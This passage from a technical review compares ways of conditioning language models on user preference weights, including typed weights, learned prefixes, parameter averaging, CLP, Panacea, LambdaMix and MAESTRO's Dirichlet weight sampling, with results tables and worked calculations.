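The conditioned Alpaca-7B took about 2 hours and 20 minutes to train, compared with 26 hours in total for the 11 separate models. For both base models, the conditioned run took almost exactly as long as the average separate run, so learning every weighting at once took no longer than learning one. Any method that trains a single model for all weightings could save about as much time, and Lee and colleagues found a similar saving with typed weights.

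The quality results are less decisive. On GPT-2, the conditioned model's hypervolume was 6% higher than that of merging and 10% higher than that of separate training. On Alpaca-7B, it was 18% higher than that of merging but nearly equal to that of separate training. An earlier preprint by Ren and colleagues gives the two nearly equal values as 0.16885 and 0.16873. With only one value per method and no measure of variation between runs, a gap that small doesn't show that either method is better.

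These hypervolumes are also computed from losses on the labelled pairs, where lower is better, whereas those for Rewards-in-Context and MOC are computed from reward-model scores of text the policy has generated. The losses measure how far the policy has shifted probability towards the preferred response in each pair. A policy can lower them by making both responses less likely, provided that the probability of the rejected one falls further, so the text it generates for users may not improve. The fronts that Ren and colleagues report as "smooth" are smooth in these losses, but the responses could still change abruptly.

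Hypervolume here is the area between the front and a fixed corner at (1.1, 1.1). If the plotted losses are the DPO losses from training, an untrained model has a loss of about 0.693 on both objectives, which gives a hypervolume of (1.1 − 0.693)², or about 0.166. The conditioned GPT-2's hypervolume would then be 17% higher than an untrained model's, the conditioned Alpaca-7B's only 2% higher, and that of the merged Alpaca-7B models lower. Because the DPO loss is large for confident mistakes, a model can rank most pairs correctly and still have a loss above 0.693. Even so, the Alpaca-7B result is weak evidence of good control.

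The comparison also cannot show whether the mask itself helps, because neither competing method feeds w to a shared language model in a simpler way, such as typed text or a plain projection. Both instead give each weighting its own model parameters. Ren and colleagues also tested a third method, MODPO, on GPT-2 and found its training unstable. Its loss divides by one of the weights, which causes problems when that weight is close to zero, and they suspect that it also conflicts with prompt tuning. They put the MODPO comparison in an appendix because it might not be fair to MODPO.

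A network that takes w can also take other numbers. Ren and colleagues built a model that also received a separate β for each objective, so a user could choose how far the model may depart from its original behaviour. The model needed more layers to work well, and they tested it only on ranking web pages.

### Simpler projections and scaled embeddings

The plain projection is the obvious alternative to the mask, since it needs only one learned vector per objective. Ren and colleagues did not compare the two on language models, so we don't know whether the networks, the mask and the eight virtual tokens are worth their extra complexity. Testing this on a model the size of GPT-2 would take little compute.

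*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) combines learned prefix embeddings with real-valued preference weights. Each prefix embedding starts as a copy of the embedding for a line break, which the pretrained model can already process. At inference, the user sets weights on three branches of the policy, for correctness, format and length. In one published example, a user wanted two cinema tickets. With 0.55 on correctness and 0.25 on each of the others, the model immediately called the right booking tool with all the required details. With 0.55 on length, it wrote a longer chain of reasoning. The weights add up to 1.05, so they are not strict shares. They seem to mix the branches' policies, as the title suggests, instead of entering the network as an input. This single example shows that the weights can affect the output, but not how reliably they do so.

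Researchers have also designed continuous encodings for numbers in general. *xVal* (2023) replaces the digits of every number with a single number token and multiplies that token's learned embedding, u, by the value, so weights of 0.7 and 0.3 enter the model as 0.7u and 0.3u. Because both weights use the same direction, the surrounding words would have to identify the objective each one belongs to. *xVal* reports better interpolation than digit-based encodings on scientific data, but does not test preference weights.

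Adapting this scheme to a current language model could be awkward. Many models rescale each row to a standard size before the first layer processes it and don't add position vectors to the embeddings, so 0.7u and 0.3u become the same vector. A copy that bypasses the first calculation keeps the original sizes, but the model has to learn to recover them in later steps. The plain projection avoids this problem because changing w changes the direction of 0.7p₁ + 0.3p₂ as well as its length.

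The value-based marker from Dutulescu and colleagues is closer to Hyper Prompt Tuning because a learned function computes its embedding. Their model must also output numbers, so they train a second component to predict the marker's embedding from the model's internal state. A weight-conditioned policy takes its weights only as input, so it could omit that component. They tested the method on numerical tasks, not on preference weights.

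### Vectors added inside the model

A developer can also apply a number after the model's first layer. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a method that starts with two sets of sentences, one with a stylistic trait and one without. The developer subtracts the model's average internal state on the second set from its average on the first to get a vector for the trait. At inference, the developer multiplies this vector by a coefficient and adds the result to the model's internal state at a chosen layer.

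The coefficient can be any real number, and the model needs no further training. But the coefficient sets the strength of a style, not the relative importance of two objectives, so a value of 0.7 does not mean a 70% share. The developer has to find a suitable value by trial. Steering several traits at once also requires a rule for combining them, such as averaging the scaled vectors or adding each at a different layer. *Steerable by Design* cites a benchmark on which steering vectors did poorly compared with simple prompting and fine-tuning.

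*Latent Preference Coding* (2025) adds a preference vector near the end of the network, where the model turns its internal state into token probabilities. The model infers this vector from the prompt instead of taking weights from the user, so the vector represents the preferences the model predicts people will have.

### Pretraining with a control input

All these methods add an input to a model that has already learned to work without it. *Steerable by Design* instead includes a control input from the start of pretraining. The paper's three-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, has an encoder that processes the control signals and a decoder that writes the text. The decoder can use the encoder's output at every step, but text in the decoder cannot alter the encoder.

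The signals describe features of the next stretch of text. The researchers derived them using an existing tool that detects about 65,000 recurring patterns in the internal states of another language model. They discarded unclear patterns, grouped similar ones and kept 844 groups. In training, the encoder receives some groups present in the coming segment and some absent from it, and the decoder learns to use this information to predict the text. The researchers also splice together segments from different documents, which makes the preceding text less useful for prediction and the signals more useful. When no one is steering the model, it predicts the features of its own next segment and uses those.

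Mancelle-3B could be steered more strongly than Pythia-2.8B, a comparable open model, and about as well as Qwen2.5-3B, which had over 20 times as much training data. It also resisted hostile prompts much better than either model. This would help against the pupil in the classroom example who types a rival prefix. Hyper Prompt Tuning gives some of the same protection because a pupil cannot type a virtual token, but the pupil's text can still weaken the prefix's influence on the response.

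The researchers did not test preference weights, and the training signals could not express them. Each group of features is marked as present, marked as absent or left out, so a user cannot give one a weight of 0.7. A version for preference weights would need real-valued signals tied to the objectives, and a new pretraining run to learn them. The researchers chose a broad set of features because adding a missing one later would mean starting again. By contrast, a developer using Hyper Prompt Tuning on GPT-2 could add an objective and retrain in under half an hour.

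## Using the weights to set the model's parameters

Typed weights, target scores and learned prefixes all reach the model through its input. A developer can instead use w to calculate the model's parameters and then run the resulting model on the user's prompt as usual. The preference weights never pass through the tokeniser or take up room in the prompt. However, the developer has to store extra parameters for each objective and, as with learned prefixes, needs direct access to the model.

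### Averaging specialist models

Rewarded Soups, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only ordinary training. The developer trains one specialist model per objective and keeps them all. When a user supplies weights, the application averages the specialists' parameters in those proportions:

$$\theta(w) = \sum_k w_k\,\theta^{(k)}$$

If a parameter is 0.50 in the helpfulness specialist and 0.30 in the harmlessness specialist, preference weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness set the merged parameter to 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.46. The application does the same for every other parameter, and the result is one model of the usual size.

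The formula does not guarantee that this model works, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Take a tiny network that multiplies its input by a and then by b. It returns the input unchanged if a and b are both 1 or both −1. The average of these two networks has a = b = 0 and always returns zero. Lee and colleagues therefore require the same architecture and starting parameters. Specialists fine-tuned from one model usually stay close enough for their averages to work, a property called linear mode connectivity.

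Even then, training optimizes only the specialists, so nothing ensures that the models averaged from them are good. Averaging can fail when an even weighting requires a kind of response that neither specialist gives. A later section works through this case.

Bone Soups, a 2025 variant by Xie and colleagues, trains the specialists on skewed mixtures of the objectives. Lee and colleagues tested it with mixtures of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). The application has to convert the user's weights into averaging proportions. If it solves for the proportions that reproduce those weights, (0.6, 0.4) requires 75% of the first specialist and 25% of the second, while (0.8, 0.2) requires 125% and −25% because it lies outside the range between the two mixtures. On humour and helpfulness, Bone Soups did about as well as MAESTRO, the typed-weight method from Lee and colleagues, but its results depended on the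 choice of mixture.

### Mixing the outputs instead

Multi-objective decoding, published by Shi and colleagues in 2024, combines the specialists' predictions instead of their parameters. For each new token, every specialist scores the whole vocabulary. The application averages these scores, called logits, in the proportions w and converts the result into probabilities. The specialists only need to share a vocabulary.

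This has a better theoretical basis than averaging parameters, because under the training goal with the KL penalty, the ideal policy for any weights is exactly such a mixture of the ideal specialists. In the example with responses A and B and a β of 0.1, the ideal helpfulness specialist gives A a probability of 98.2% and the ideal harmlessness specialist gives it 0.7%, so the log odds of A over B are 4 and −5. At weights of (0.8, 0.2), their weighted average is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 90%, the same as the ideal calculated earlier. Averaging the two probabilities directly would give only 79%.

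The match is exact for whole responses, but mixing token by token only approximates it. Real specialists are also imperfect. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues could limit the resulting loss only if each specialist gave reasonable probability to the responses the other favoured.

The method also takes a lot of computation, because every specialist has to process every token. Five objectives take five times as much computation as one, and all the specialists have to stay in memory. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues timed a related method that mixes a fine-tuned model's logits with those of the original model. Generation took nearly twice as long as with averaged parameters, because averaging happens once, before the first token.

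### Training the averages

Conditional Language Policy (CLP), the main method in the 2024 paper by Wang, Kidambi and colleagues at Google, uses the same averaging formula but trains the averaged models directly. The developer starts with one copy of the parameters per objective, all identical to the original model's, and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a weight vector and a batch of prompts.
2. Average the copies in the proportions w.
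3. Have the averaged model write responses.
4. Score the responses, combine the scores with the same w and subtract the KL penalty.
5. Update every copy.

In the last step, each copy's gradient is the averaged model's gradient multiplied by that copy's weight. With weights of (0.8, 0.2), the helpfulness copy's gradient is four times as large as the harmlessness copy's, and both point in the same direction. A copy with a weight of zero does not change. The copies become different because each one changes most when its own objective has the most weight. Unlike the specialists in Rewarded Soups, the copies learn from responses they produced together.

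CLP can also give users a second setting, for how far the model departs from its original behaviour, by including the original parameters in the average. Suppose the reward counts 99 times as much as the KL penalty at the strongest setting, and the user wants it to count 9 times as much. The application then combines 9/99 (about 9%) of the trained average with 91% of the original parameters. In a test with a fixed reward, this moved the model smoothly between its original behaviour and that of the fully fine-tuned model.

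### Which parameters to condition

A developer need not copy the whole model. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues compared three versions of CLP on T5, the Google model family from the prompt-tuning experiments. For T5-large, which has 770 million parameters, and two objectives, the storage works out roughly as follows:

| Version | Copied for each objective | Parameters stored |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything | 1,540 million |
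| Attention | 12 of the 24 attention layers, about 20% of the model | 924 million |
| Output | The final layer, which scores the vocabulary | About 800 million |

Conditioning the attention layers on the preference weights can alter how the model processes an article. If the weights condition only the output layer, all the earlier processing stays the same for every user, and the weights can only change how likely each word is given the resulting internal state.

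The main test used news summaries and the 220-million-parameter T5-base, with rewards for factual accuracy, similarity to a reference summary (ROUGE) and general quality. The full and attention versions produced wide, evenly spaced fronts that largely dominated those of Rewarded Soups, trained for the same total number of steps. The output version's results mostly bunched together. With all three rewards, Rewarded Soups did best when one reward had all the weight, because it then uses only that reward's specialist. At intermediate weightings, the full version was consistently better, and the attention version came close to it with a fifth of the extra memory.

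A larger test, with a 3-billion-parameter policy and 11-billion-parameter reward models, gave similar results. The full and attention versions again performed best, and the output version collapsed to a small region.

The summaries of the article about Dave Cash, the disc jockey, show the same pattern. With 80% of the weight on accuracy, the full version wrote only that a radio DJ had marked the anniversary of his first broadcast, which was vague but correct. With 80% on ROUGE, it called him Kenny and placed his first show on Radio London, both of which were wrong. The attention version called him Kenny at every setting, and its summary changed only by three added words at the last one. The output version wrote the same sentence at all three settings.

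### CLP against typed weights

Wang, Kidambi and colleagues trained the typed-weight model mentioned earlier on the same rewards, so their experiments compare two ways of supplying the weights. Typed weights did well on average quality and, like CLP, largely dominated Rewarded Soups. They did worse on steerability:

| Condition | Typed weights | CLP, full and attention versions |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 training steps | Little response to the weights | Already steerable |
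| 60,000 training steps | Beginning to respond | Still more steerable |
| T5-small, 60 million parameters | Collapsed to a point | Wide front |
| T5-large, 770 million parameters | Much wider front | Wide front |

The last two rows are for accuracy against general quality, and typed weights were less predictable on other pairs. Extra training helped typed weights, but even after 90,000 steps they did not match the full version after 10,000.

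An automated evaluation pointed the same way. Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared summaries of 2,000 articles, judging which was more concise when accuracy had 80% of the weight and which was better and more comprehensive when quality had 80%. The differences in win rate, in percentage points, were as follows:

| CLP version | Against typed weights | Against Rewarded Soups |
|---|---|---|
| Full | +11.6 | +4.9 |
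| Attention | +16.5 | +9.5 |
| Output | About level | −3.1 |

These summaries came from T5-large, where typed weights had produced well-spread results, so CLP's lead here does not depend on the smallest model's collapse. The attention version also did better than the full version, although fewer of its parameters are conditioned on the weights. Both findings rest on only two weightings.

CLP's advantage is a 2024 result on small models. Typed weights worked better with larger models and further training, and current models are far larger than T5, so the gap could have narrowed or disappeared. The two methods can also be combined. Adding typed weights to the full version of CLP slightly improved steerability on one pair of rewards and made little difference on another.

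### Panacea

For a model with billions of parameters, even the attention layers are expensive to copy. Panacea, published by Zhong and colleagues in 2024, puts the weights into LoRA matrices instead. It writes the matrix that LoRA adds in the form of a singular value decomposition, as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern is the product of one column and one row, and a number called a singular value sets its strength:

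$$W(w) = W_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{r} \sigma_j\, u_j v_j^{\top} + s\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, a_k b_k^{\top}$$

W₀ is the frozen matrix. The first sum contains r shared patterns, whose strengths σ are learned and stay the same for all users. The second contains one pattern for each of the K objectives, whose strength is the user's weight for that objective multiplied by a learned scale s. If s is 2, weights of (0.8, 0.2) give the two objective patterns strengths of 1.6 and 0.4. An extra training penalty keeps the patterns distinct.

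The entries of W(w) still change linearly with the weights, and Wang, Kidambi and colleagues note that Panacea can be seen as a case of CLP. But the weights control very little of each matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an objective's pattern has 8,192 numbers, while a full copy would have almost 17 million.

Lee and colleagues compared Panacea with MAESTRO, which takes typed weights, on Llama-2 7B. On conversations scored for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, MAESTRO dominated Panacea across the range of weights, and it took 8.95 GPU hours to train against Panacea's 20.37. MAESTRO's lead was largest on the dataset with the longer prompts. If long prompts had seriously diluted the typed weights, Panacea should have caught up there, because it keeps the weights out of the prompt.

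This result and the one on T5 seem to conflict because the two studies tested different things. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues did not test Panacea or any policy above three billion parameters, and Lee and colleagues did not include CLP among their five baselines. MAESTRO also chooses its training weights differently from Panacea, as the next section explains, and, unlike Panacea, describes the objectives in the prompt. When Lee and colleagues removed those descriptions, the fronts narrowed at the extremes, so the descriptions contributed to the result. Their comparison therefore shows that a well-trained typed-weight model can beat one form of parameter conditioning, but it does not isolate the effect of the input method.

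### One adapter per objective

A more direct comparison comes from Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*. Their method, LambdaMix, gives each objective a complete LoRA adapter and trains the adapters together:

$$W(w) = W_0 + c\sum_{k} w_k\, B_k A_k$$

B_k and A_k are the two small matrices for objective k, and c is a fixed scale. The formula resembles Panacea's, but each objective has its own rank-8 adapter, equivalent to eight patterns, and the objectives have no shared part.

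For each prompt, the model writes eight responses using the mixed adapters, and the reward models score them. The method rescales each reward model's eight scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then combines the scores using the same weights that mixed the adapters, and trains the model to make the better responses more likely. This is a form of group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares responses to the same prompt.

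Karouzos and Aletras also tested what happens when the weights affect only part of this procedure. They used Qwen3.5-9B with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, and evaluated every model at the same 11 settings. The span is the difference between the highest and lowest average score:

| Training weights affect | Hypervolume | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter mixture and reward | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
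| Adapter mixture only | 0.814 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Reward only | 0.796 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Neither | 0.820 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Separate adapters alone gave the user almost no control. In the second row, every mixture was trained toward the same even balance. In the third, training always mixed the adapters half and half, so nothing tied one to helpfulness and the other to harmlessness. The user's weights had a large effect only when each mixture was trained on the matching reward.

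Scores for individual responses can also be less regular than the means. In one published example, the model was asked about manipulation techniques in marketing. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declined and offered ethical strategies. With even weights, it explained how sellers create a sense of scarcity, and with all the weight on helpfulness, it described misleading reference prices. The harmlessness scores were 10.6, 5.8 and 7.8 respectively, so the response with even weights scored lowest.

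### Routing between adapters

Another option is to train the adapters separately and then learn how to combine them. The hierarchical mixture of experts (HoE), published by Zhuo Li and colleagues in 2026, uses a router, a small network that selects which adapters the model applies.

Karouzos and Aletras built a version with three adapters, one for each of two objectives and a third made by merging those two. They then froze the adapters and trained a router to select two of the three. This takes three training stages instead of LambdaMix's one, but the developer can reuse existing single-objective adapters, and the router can learn a more flexible response to the weights than a fixed average.

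On Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, this version had a higher hypervolume than LambdaMix on the helpfulness and harmlessness task (0.784 against 0.763) and on mathematics problems with formatting instructions (0.558 against 0.529). It also covered a wider range of scores. On the three Qwen models, LambdaMix had the higher hypervolume on both tasks.

A wide range was not always useful. On the mathematics task with Qwen3.6-27B, the router's accuracy varied by 77 percentage points across the settings and LambdaMix's by 48, but much of the router's extra range came from less accurate answers. LambdaMix kept more of its accuracy than the router did at the settings that favoured the formatting instructions.

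### Direct comparisons on newer models

Karouzos and Aletras tested typed weights, Panacea and LambdaMix on the same models and data. They used four models for each of the two tasks above and two models for a third task, which was to rewrite online comments to remove clues about the author while keeping the wording. LambdaMix had a higher hypervolume than typed weights in all ten combinations of model and task, and typed weights had a higher hypervolume than Panacea in seven.

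For helpfulness and harmlessness, the hypervolumes were:

| Base model | LambdaMix | Typed weights | Panacea | Base model without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.763 | 0.440 | 0.373 | 0.367 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.791 | 0.747 | 0.633 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.874 | 0.776 | 0.691 | 0.685 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.855 | 0.796 | 0.707 | 0.697 |

The difference in control was larger than the difference in hypervolume. On Qwen3.5-9B, moving the typed weights from one extreme to the other changed the average helpfulness score by 0.30, compared with 1.93 for LambdaMix. On Olmo, raising the typed weight on an objective by 0.1 lowered that objective's score in five cases out of ten, which is the rate expected if the weights had no effect.

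The comparison also casts doubt on some earlier results. MOC's developers reported that it ordered the settings perfectly, but in this comparison it put many of them in the wrong order. PRISM, the learned-prefix method from the cinema ticket example, barely responded to the weights. Karouzos and Aletras adapted both methods to their own training procedure, so the original versions might have done better.

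Panacea's figures are the least informative, because its low scores may be due to unsuitable training settings. They are barely above those of the untrained base model, which suggests that this version had hardly learned anything. Karouzos and Aletras started its singular values and its preference scale at zero, and their default learning rate was 0.000001 for 500 updates. Their optimizer moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each update. If the default applied, the scale could not have moved much beyond 0.0005, so the preference weights could hardly affect the model.

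The test of typed weights was fairer, but not ideal. The prompt ended with labels such as "pku_helpfulness" followed by the weights, and did not describe the objectives. The typed-weight model also had half as many trained parameters, because it used one adapter and LambdaMix used two. Most importantly, both methods trained on only 32,000 responses. T5 needed 60,000 steps of 32 prompts each, or about 1.9 million prompts, to become steerable with typed weights. Larger models probably learn faster, but the experiment may partly measure how quickly a model learns to use the weights under each method.

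*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a second comparison, from a different problem. It trains a single policy that takes a risk level between 0 and 1 instead of a weight vector, so the user can choose how strongly to avoid rare bad responses. If the policy writes ten responses to a prompt, training at a risk level of 0.2 tries to raise the average score of the worst two, and training at a level of 1 tries to raise the average of all ten.

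They compared three ways of supplying the risk level to Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters: as text in the prompt, through the attention layers and through the output layer. In the last two, a small network converts the risk level into proportions for mixing five sets of added parameters. They trained the network to make this conversion because the risk level affects the training goal unevenly, especially near zero.

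Both forms of parameter conditioning beat the typed risk level, including at levels left out of training. Conditioning attention worked only slightly better than conditioning the output layer, unlike in the tests on T5. It also added fewer parameters (0.74 million, compared with 2.03 million) and used less GPU memory during training (15 gigabytes, compared with 23). Five sets of parameters were enough. Going to 16 improved the average score by only 0.4%, and with 32 it fell slightly.

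Liu and colleagues also tested output mixing, by training separate models at several risk levels and mixing the logits of the two models nearest the target level. On a safety task at a risk level of 0.2, this scored 7.20. The single attention-conditioned model did better, scoring 8.54, close to the 8.58 of a separate model trained at exactly that level.

The result for typed input matches those on T5, but Pythia-70M is only about the size of the T5 model on which typed weights collapsed. The task also differs, since a single risk level does not trade one objective against another. Karouzos and Aletras's study is therefore better evidence for models of a practical size. However, it did not test CLP's full or attention versions, and it used typed weights without the descriptions and adaptive sampling that Lee and colleagues used. No published comparison in this group tests the strongest versions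 of each approach together.

### Storage and serving

The cost of running these methods depends mainly on how many parameters they copy. Karouzos and Aletras give these figures for Qwen3.5-9B and two objectives:

| Method | Training runs | Responses generated in training | Stored adapter parameters | Available weightings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed weights | 1 | 32,000 | 6.6 million | Any |
| LambdaMix | 1 | 32,000 | 13.2 million | Any |
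| Merged specialists | 2 | 64,000 | 13.2 million | Any |
| Hierarchical experts | 3 | 96,000 | 19.9 million | Any |
| Separate specialists | 5 | 160,000 | 33.1 million | 5 |

At two bytes per parameter, the two LambdaMix adapters take up about 26 megabytes and the base model about 18 gigabytes. Each further objective would add 13 megabytes. Rewarded Soups with fully fine-tuned specialists, or the full version of CLP, would need another 18 gigabytes for each objective after the first.

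Changing the preference weights means recalculating the averaged parameters. For two full copies of a seven-billion-parameter model, the processor must read 28 gigabytes and write 14. A GPU that moves two terabytes per second could do this in about a fiftieth of a second, provided all three models fit in its memory. This delay is small for one user who occasionally moves a slider, but large if every request arrives with different weights.

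Batching is the harder problem. GPUs work efficiently when they process many users' requests together, because they read each parameter matrix only once for the whole batch. When users type their weights into the prompt, they all share the same parameters and only the prompts differ. If the server instead averages parameters according to each user's weights, a user at (0.8, 0.2) and another at (0.5, 0.5) need different matrices, so the server has to process their requests separately or hold a model in memory for each setting.

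LoRA adapters offer a way around this if the server does not merge them into the base model. For a user's internal vector x, a layer can calculate

$$W(w)\,x = W_0x + c\sum_k w_k\,B_k(A_kx)$$

The product W₀x, which takes most of the computation, uses the same matrix for everyone, and so do the products with the adapters. Only the last multiplication by w_k differs between users. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, two adapters of rank 8 add less than 1% to the number of multiplications, so users with different weights can share a batch with almost no extra computation. If everyone uses the same weights, the developer can merge the adapters into the base model, which removes the extra multiplications.

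The same approach works for the attention version of CLP, but takes more computation. The server runs the whole batch through every copy of the conditioned layers and mixes the results using each user's weights. With two copies of a fifth of the model, this adds about 20% to the computation. If the whole model is copied instead, the computation doubles, and the method no longer saves any compared with output mixing.

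Changing the weights in the middle of a conversation also makes the model's stored results out of date. A language model normally stores its intermediate results for the text so far, so that it does not have to process that text again for every new token. After the change, those results still come from the old parameters. The application can process the conversation again, or continue with results from two different settings, which the model did not encounter in training. Changing weights typed at the start of the prompt causes the same problem, because the results for all the later text depend on them. If the application types the weights after the user's question, as Karouzos and Aletras did, it can keep the stored results for everything before them.

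## Choosing which weights to train on

At each training step, a weight-conditioned policy generates a response using a weight vector, and the developer uses the same vector to combine the reward models' scores. This holds whether the weights enter as text, as a learned prefix or through the parameters. The developer draws these vectors from the distribution p in the training goal.

With unlimited capacity and training time, the rule for drawing weights would hardly matter, because a policy that gave the best possible responses at every weighting would maximize the average reward under any p that covers the whole range. Real training involves compromises, and the average depends most on the weightings drawn most often. Lee and colleagues prove a simple version of this. Suppose 90% of the draws fall where the trade-off is easy for the policy and 10% fall where it is hard. An update that raises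 the weighted reward by 0.1 at the easy weightings and lowers it by 0.1 at the hard ones raises the average by 0.08, so training on the average favours it.

### What alpha does

Panacea draws weights evenly and adds extra draws at the extremes. CLP, MO-ODPO and MAESTRO use a Dirichlet distribution, which gives a weight vector the density

$$p(w) \propto \prod_k w_k^{\,\alpha_k - 1}$$

The Dirichlet distribution has one parameter per objective, and developers usually set them all to the same value, alpha. When alpha is 1, the exponents in the density are zero, so every weight vector is equally likely. Below 1, the exponents are negative, so the density rises as any weight approaches zero and most draws favour one objective. Above 1, the density falls to zero as any weight approaches zero, and draws cluster around an even split.

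The table shows how this works for two objectives. The second column gives the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles of the first weight, and the second weight is 1 minus the first. For example, the first entry for an alpha of 0.5 corresponds to the weight vector (0.02, 0.98).

| Alpha | Typical values of the first weight | Draws with over 90% on one objective | Draws with 40–60% on each |
|---|---|---|---|
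| 0.3 | 0.00, 0.12, 0.50, 0.88, 1.00 | 57% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.02, 0.21, 0.50, 0.79, 0.98 | 41% | 13% |
| 0.7 | 0.06, 0.26, 0.50, 0.74, 0.94 | 30% | 16% |
| 1 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.30, 0.42, 0.50, 0.58, 0.70 | 0.2% | 47% |

With the same alpha, draws put nearly all the weight on one objective less often as the number of objectives grows. At an alpha of 1, one objective gets over 90% of the weight in 20% of draws with two objectives, 3% with three and 0.05% with five. A developer who adds objectives without changing alpha will therefore train the model on fewer requests with such lopsided weights.

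### How the choice changed results

Wang, Kidambi and colleagues tested the effect of alpha on CLP with a three-billion-parameter policy that summarized Reddit posts under rewards for factual accuracy and general quality. They trained it for 6,000 steps at each of three alphas: 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. As alpha fell, the sampled weights moved towards the extremes and steerability tended to improve, though the Pareto front was sometimes slightly worse. The same methods looked best at all three alphas.

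The gain may come partly from CLP's update rule, which moves the copies of the parameters apart in proportion to the difference between the weights. That difference averages 0.50 at an alpha of 1 and 0.73 at an alpha of 0.3.

Gupta and colleagues got their best MO-ODPO results with an alpha of 1.0 on the Anthropic-HH dialogues and 0.7 on the TL;DR summaries. The same values worked best for the reinforcement-learning baseline that used the same text prefix. Lowering alpha for dialogue or raising it for summaries caused the collapses described earlier.

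Lee and colleagues compared three fixed choices on Anthropic-HH: (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1) and (5, 5). For harmlessness and helpfulness, (5, 5) was the best. For humour and helpfulness, (5, 5) was the worst, and the front collapsed. Using (0.5, 0.5) recovered much of the front.

In these results, the best alpha seems to depend more on the objectives than on the method. Two teams using different models and training algorithms found that central weights helped with harmlessness and helpfulness on Anthropic-HH. Two teams also found that more extreme weights made summaries of Reddit posts more steerable.

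A measurement by Lee and colleagues may explain why. They took responses from a model trained for neither objective and counted how often two reward models ranked a pair of responses in the same order. The reward models agreed on 26% of pairs for harmlessness and helpfulness, 38% for humour and helpfulness, and 44% for summary quality and faithfulness, where chance is 50%. The objectives that conflicted most therefore did best with central weights. A policy learns what the weights mean from cases where the objectives disagree, so when such cases are common, it may learn enough from modest differences in weight. This is a conjecture from three pairs of objectives, but if it holds, a developer could estimate a suitable alpha before training by scoring a few thousand responses.

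Tuning alpha does not always prevent the front from collapsing. Lee and colleagues reimplemented MO-ODPO on Llama-2 7B with LoRA and tried alphas of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, along with several learning rates and values of β. The fronts stayed collapsed, and extra passes through the data moved them outwards slightly without spreading them. They attribute the collapse to their setting, since the original work trained all the parameters of a different model.

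### Moving the distribution during training

MAESTRO avoids a fixed alpha by adjusting the distribution as the policy learns. Its objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \min_{\alpha} \; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[J_w(\pi_\theta)\big]$$

J_w is the policy's average weighted reward when it receives the weights w. The minimization looks for the Dirichlet distribution under which the current policy scores worst, and the maximization trains the policy to score well under that distribution. Lee and colleagues call the part that adjusts alpha the adversary. For two objectives, alpha starts at (1, 1), and each iteration has four steps:

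1. Draw a weight vector for each of eight prompts, have the policy respond, and score the responses.
2. Use the scores to shift alpha towards the weights that did worst.
3. Draw new weights for 64 prompts from the updated distribution.
4. Have the policy respond to these prompts and train it on the results with PPO.

A simpler adversary would pick the single worst weight vector at each iteration. Training would then reward improvement only at that vector, and the choice could jump across the range from one iteration to the next. A Dirichlet distribution spreads training over nearby weight vectors. MAESTRO keeps each Dirichlet parameter between 0.001 and 100, and even with both parameters at 100, the first weight varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.035.

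The Dirichlet distribution is also limited in the shapes it can take. With two objectives, it can have one peak in the middle or pile up towards one or both ends. If the policy did badly at (0.3, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.3) but well at (0.5, 0.5), no Dirichlet distribution could concentrate on both weak settings while avoiding the strong one between them.

### One update, worked through

For each objective i, the adversary calculates

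$$g_i = \frac{1}{B}\sum_j (R_j - b)\big(\ln w_{j,i} - \mathbb{E}[\ln w_i]\big), \qquad \alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i\, e^{-\eta g_i}$$

B is the number of responses, R_j is the weighted score of response j, and b is the average score. The second bracket is the logarithm of the drawn weight minus the expected value of that logarithm under the current distribution. If responses with a high weight on objective i score above average, g_i is positive and α_i falls, so later draws put less weight on that objective. Multiplying by an exponential keeps every α_i positive, which a Dirichlet distribution requires.

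Suppose that α is (1, 1), η is 0.1 and the batch has only two responses. The response written under (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.6 and the one written under (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.4, so b is 0.5. When both parameters are 1, the expected logarithm is −1, and the calculation is

$$g_1 = \tfrac12\big[0.1(-0.105+1) - 0.1(-0.693+1)\big] = 0.029$$
$$g_2 = \tfrac12\big[0.1(-2.303+1) - 0.1(-0.693+1)\big] = -0.080$$

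The new parameters are e^(−0.0029) = 0.997 and e^(0.0080) = 1.008. The average weight on the second objective rises from 0.500 to 0.503, which moves training away from the setting that scored well. One step changes almost nothing, and with only eight responses, many steps will move the average in the wrong direction by chance. But one pass through the 30,000 training prompts of BeaverTails, a set of questions that mostly invite harmful answers, takes about 470 steps, so a consistent tendency can add up to a large shift.

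### Why the adversary uses smoothed ranks

If harmlessness scores ranged over ten points and helpfulness scores over one, the adversary would mostly respond to harmlessness. Larger scores would also make larger steps. Lee and colleagues therefore replace each reward r_j with

$$\tilde r_j = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{j' \ne j} \sigma\big(\tau(r_j - r_{j'})\big)$$

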